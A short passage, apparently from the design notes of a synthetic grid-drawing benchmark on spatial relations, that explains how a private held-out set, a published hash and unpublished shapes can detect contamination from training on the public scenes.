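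Once the dataset is public, it may enter the training data of later models. A private set of 400 scenes from the same generator gives some protection. If the builder drew it without regard to position, about 44 of its scenes would share their shapes, colours and relation with a public one (400 × 400 / 3,600). Each relation has 30 possible placements on the 6 × 6 grid, so one or two scenes would match in position as well. The program can skip these combinations. Publishing a hash of the private file would let others confirm later that it hasn't changed.

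Generating new scenes doesn't protect against the effects of training on other scenes from the same generator. Such training couldn't raise the blind score here, but it could teach a model a special way of handling these drawings. Keeping some shapes private would help to detect this. Four unpublished shapes give 12 × 30 × 4 = 1,440 scenes, enough for another sample of 400. If a later model scores 98% with the public shapes and 80% with the private ones, a circuit found on the public drawings may be a product of that training. The experimenter should then test the circuit on the private shapes before claiming that it handles spatial relations in general.
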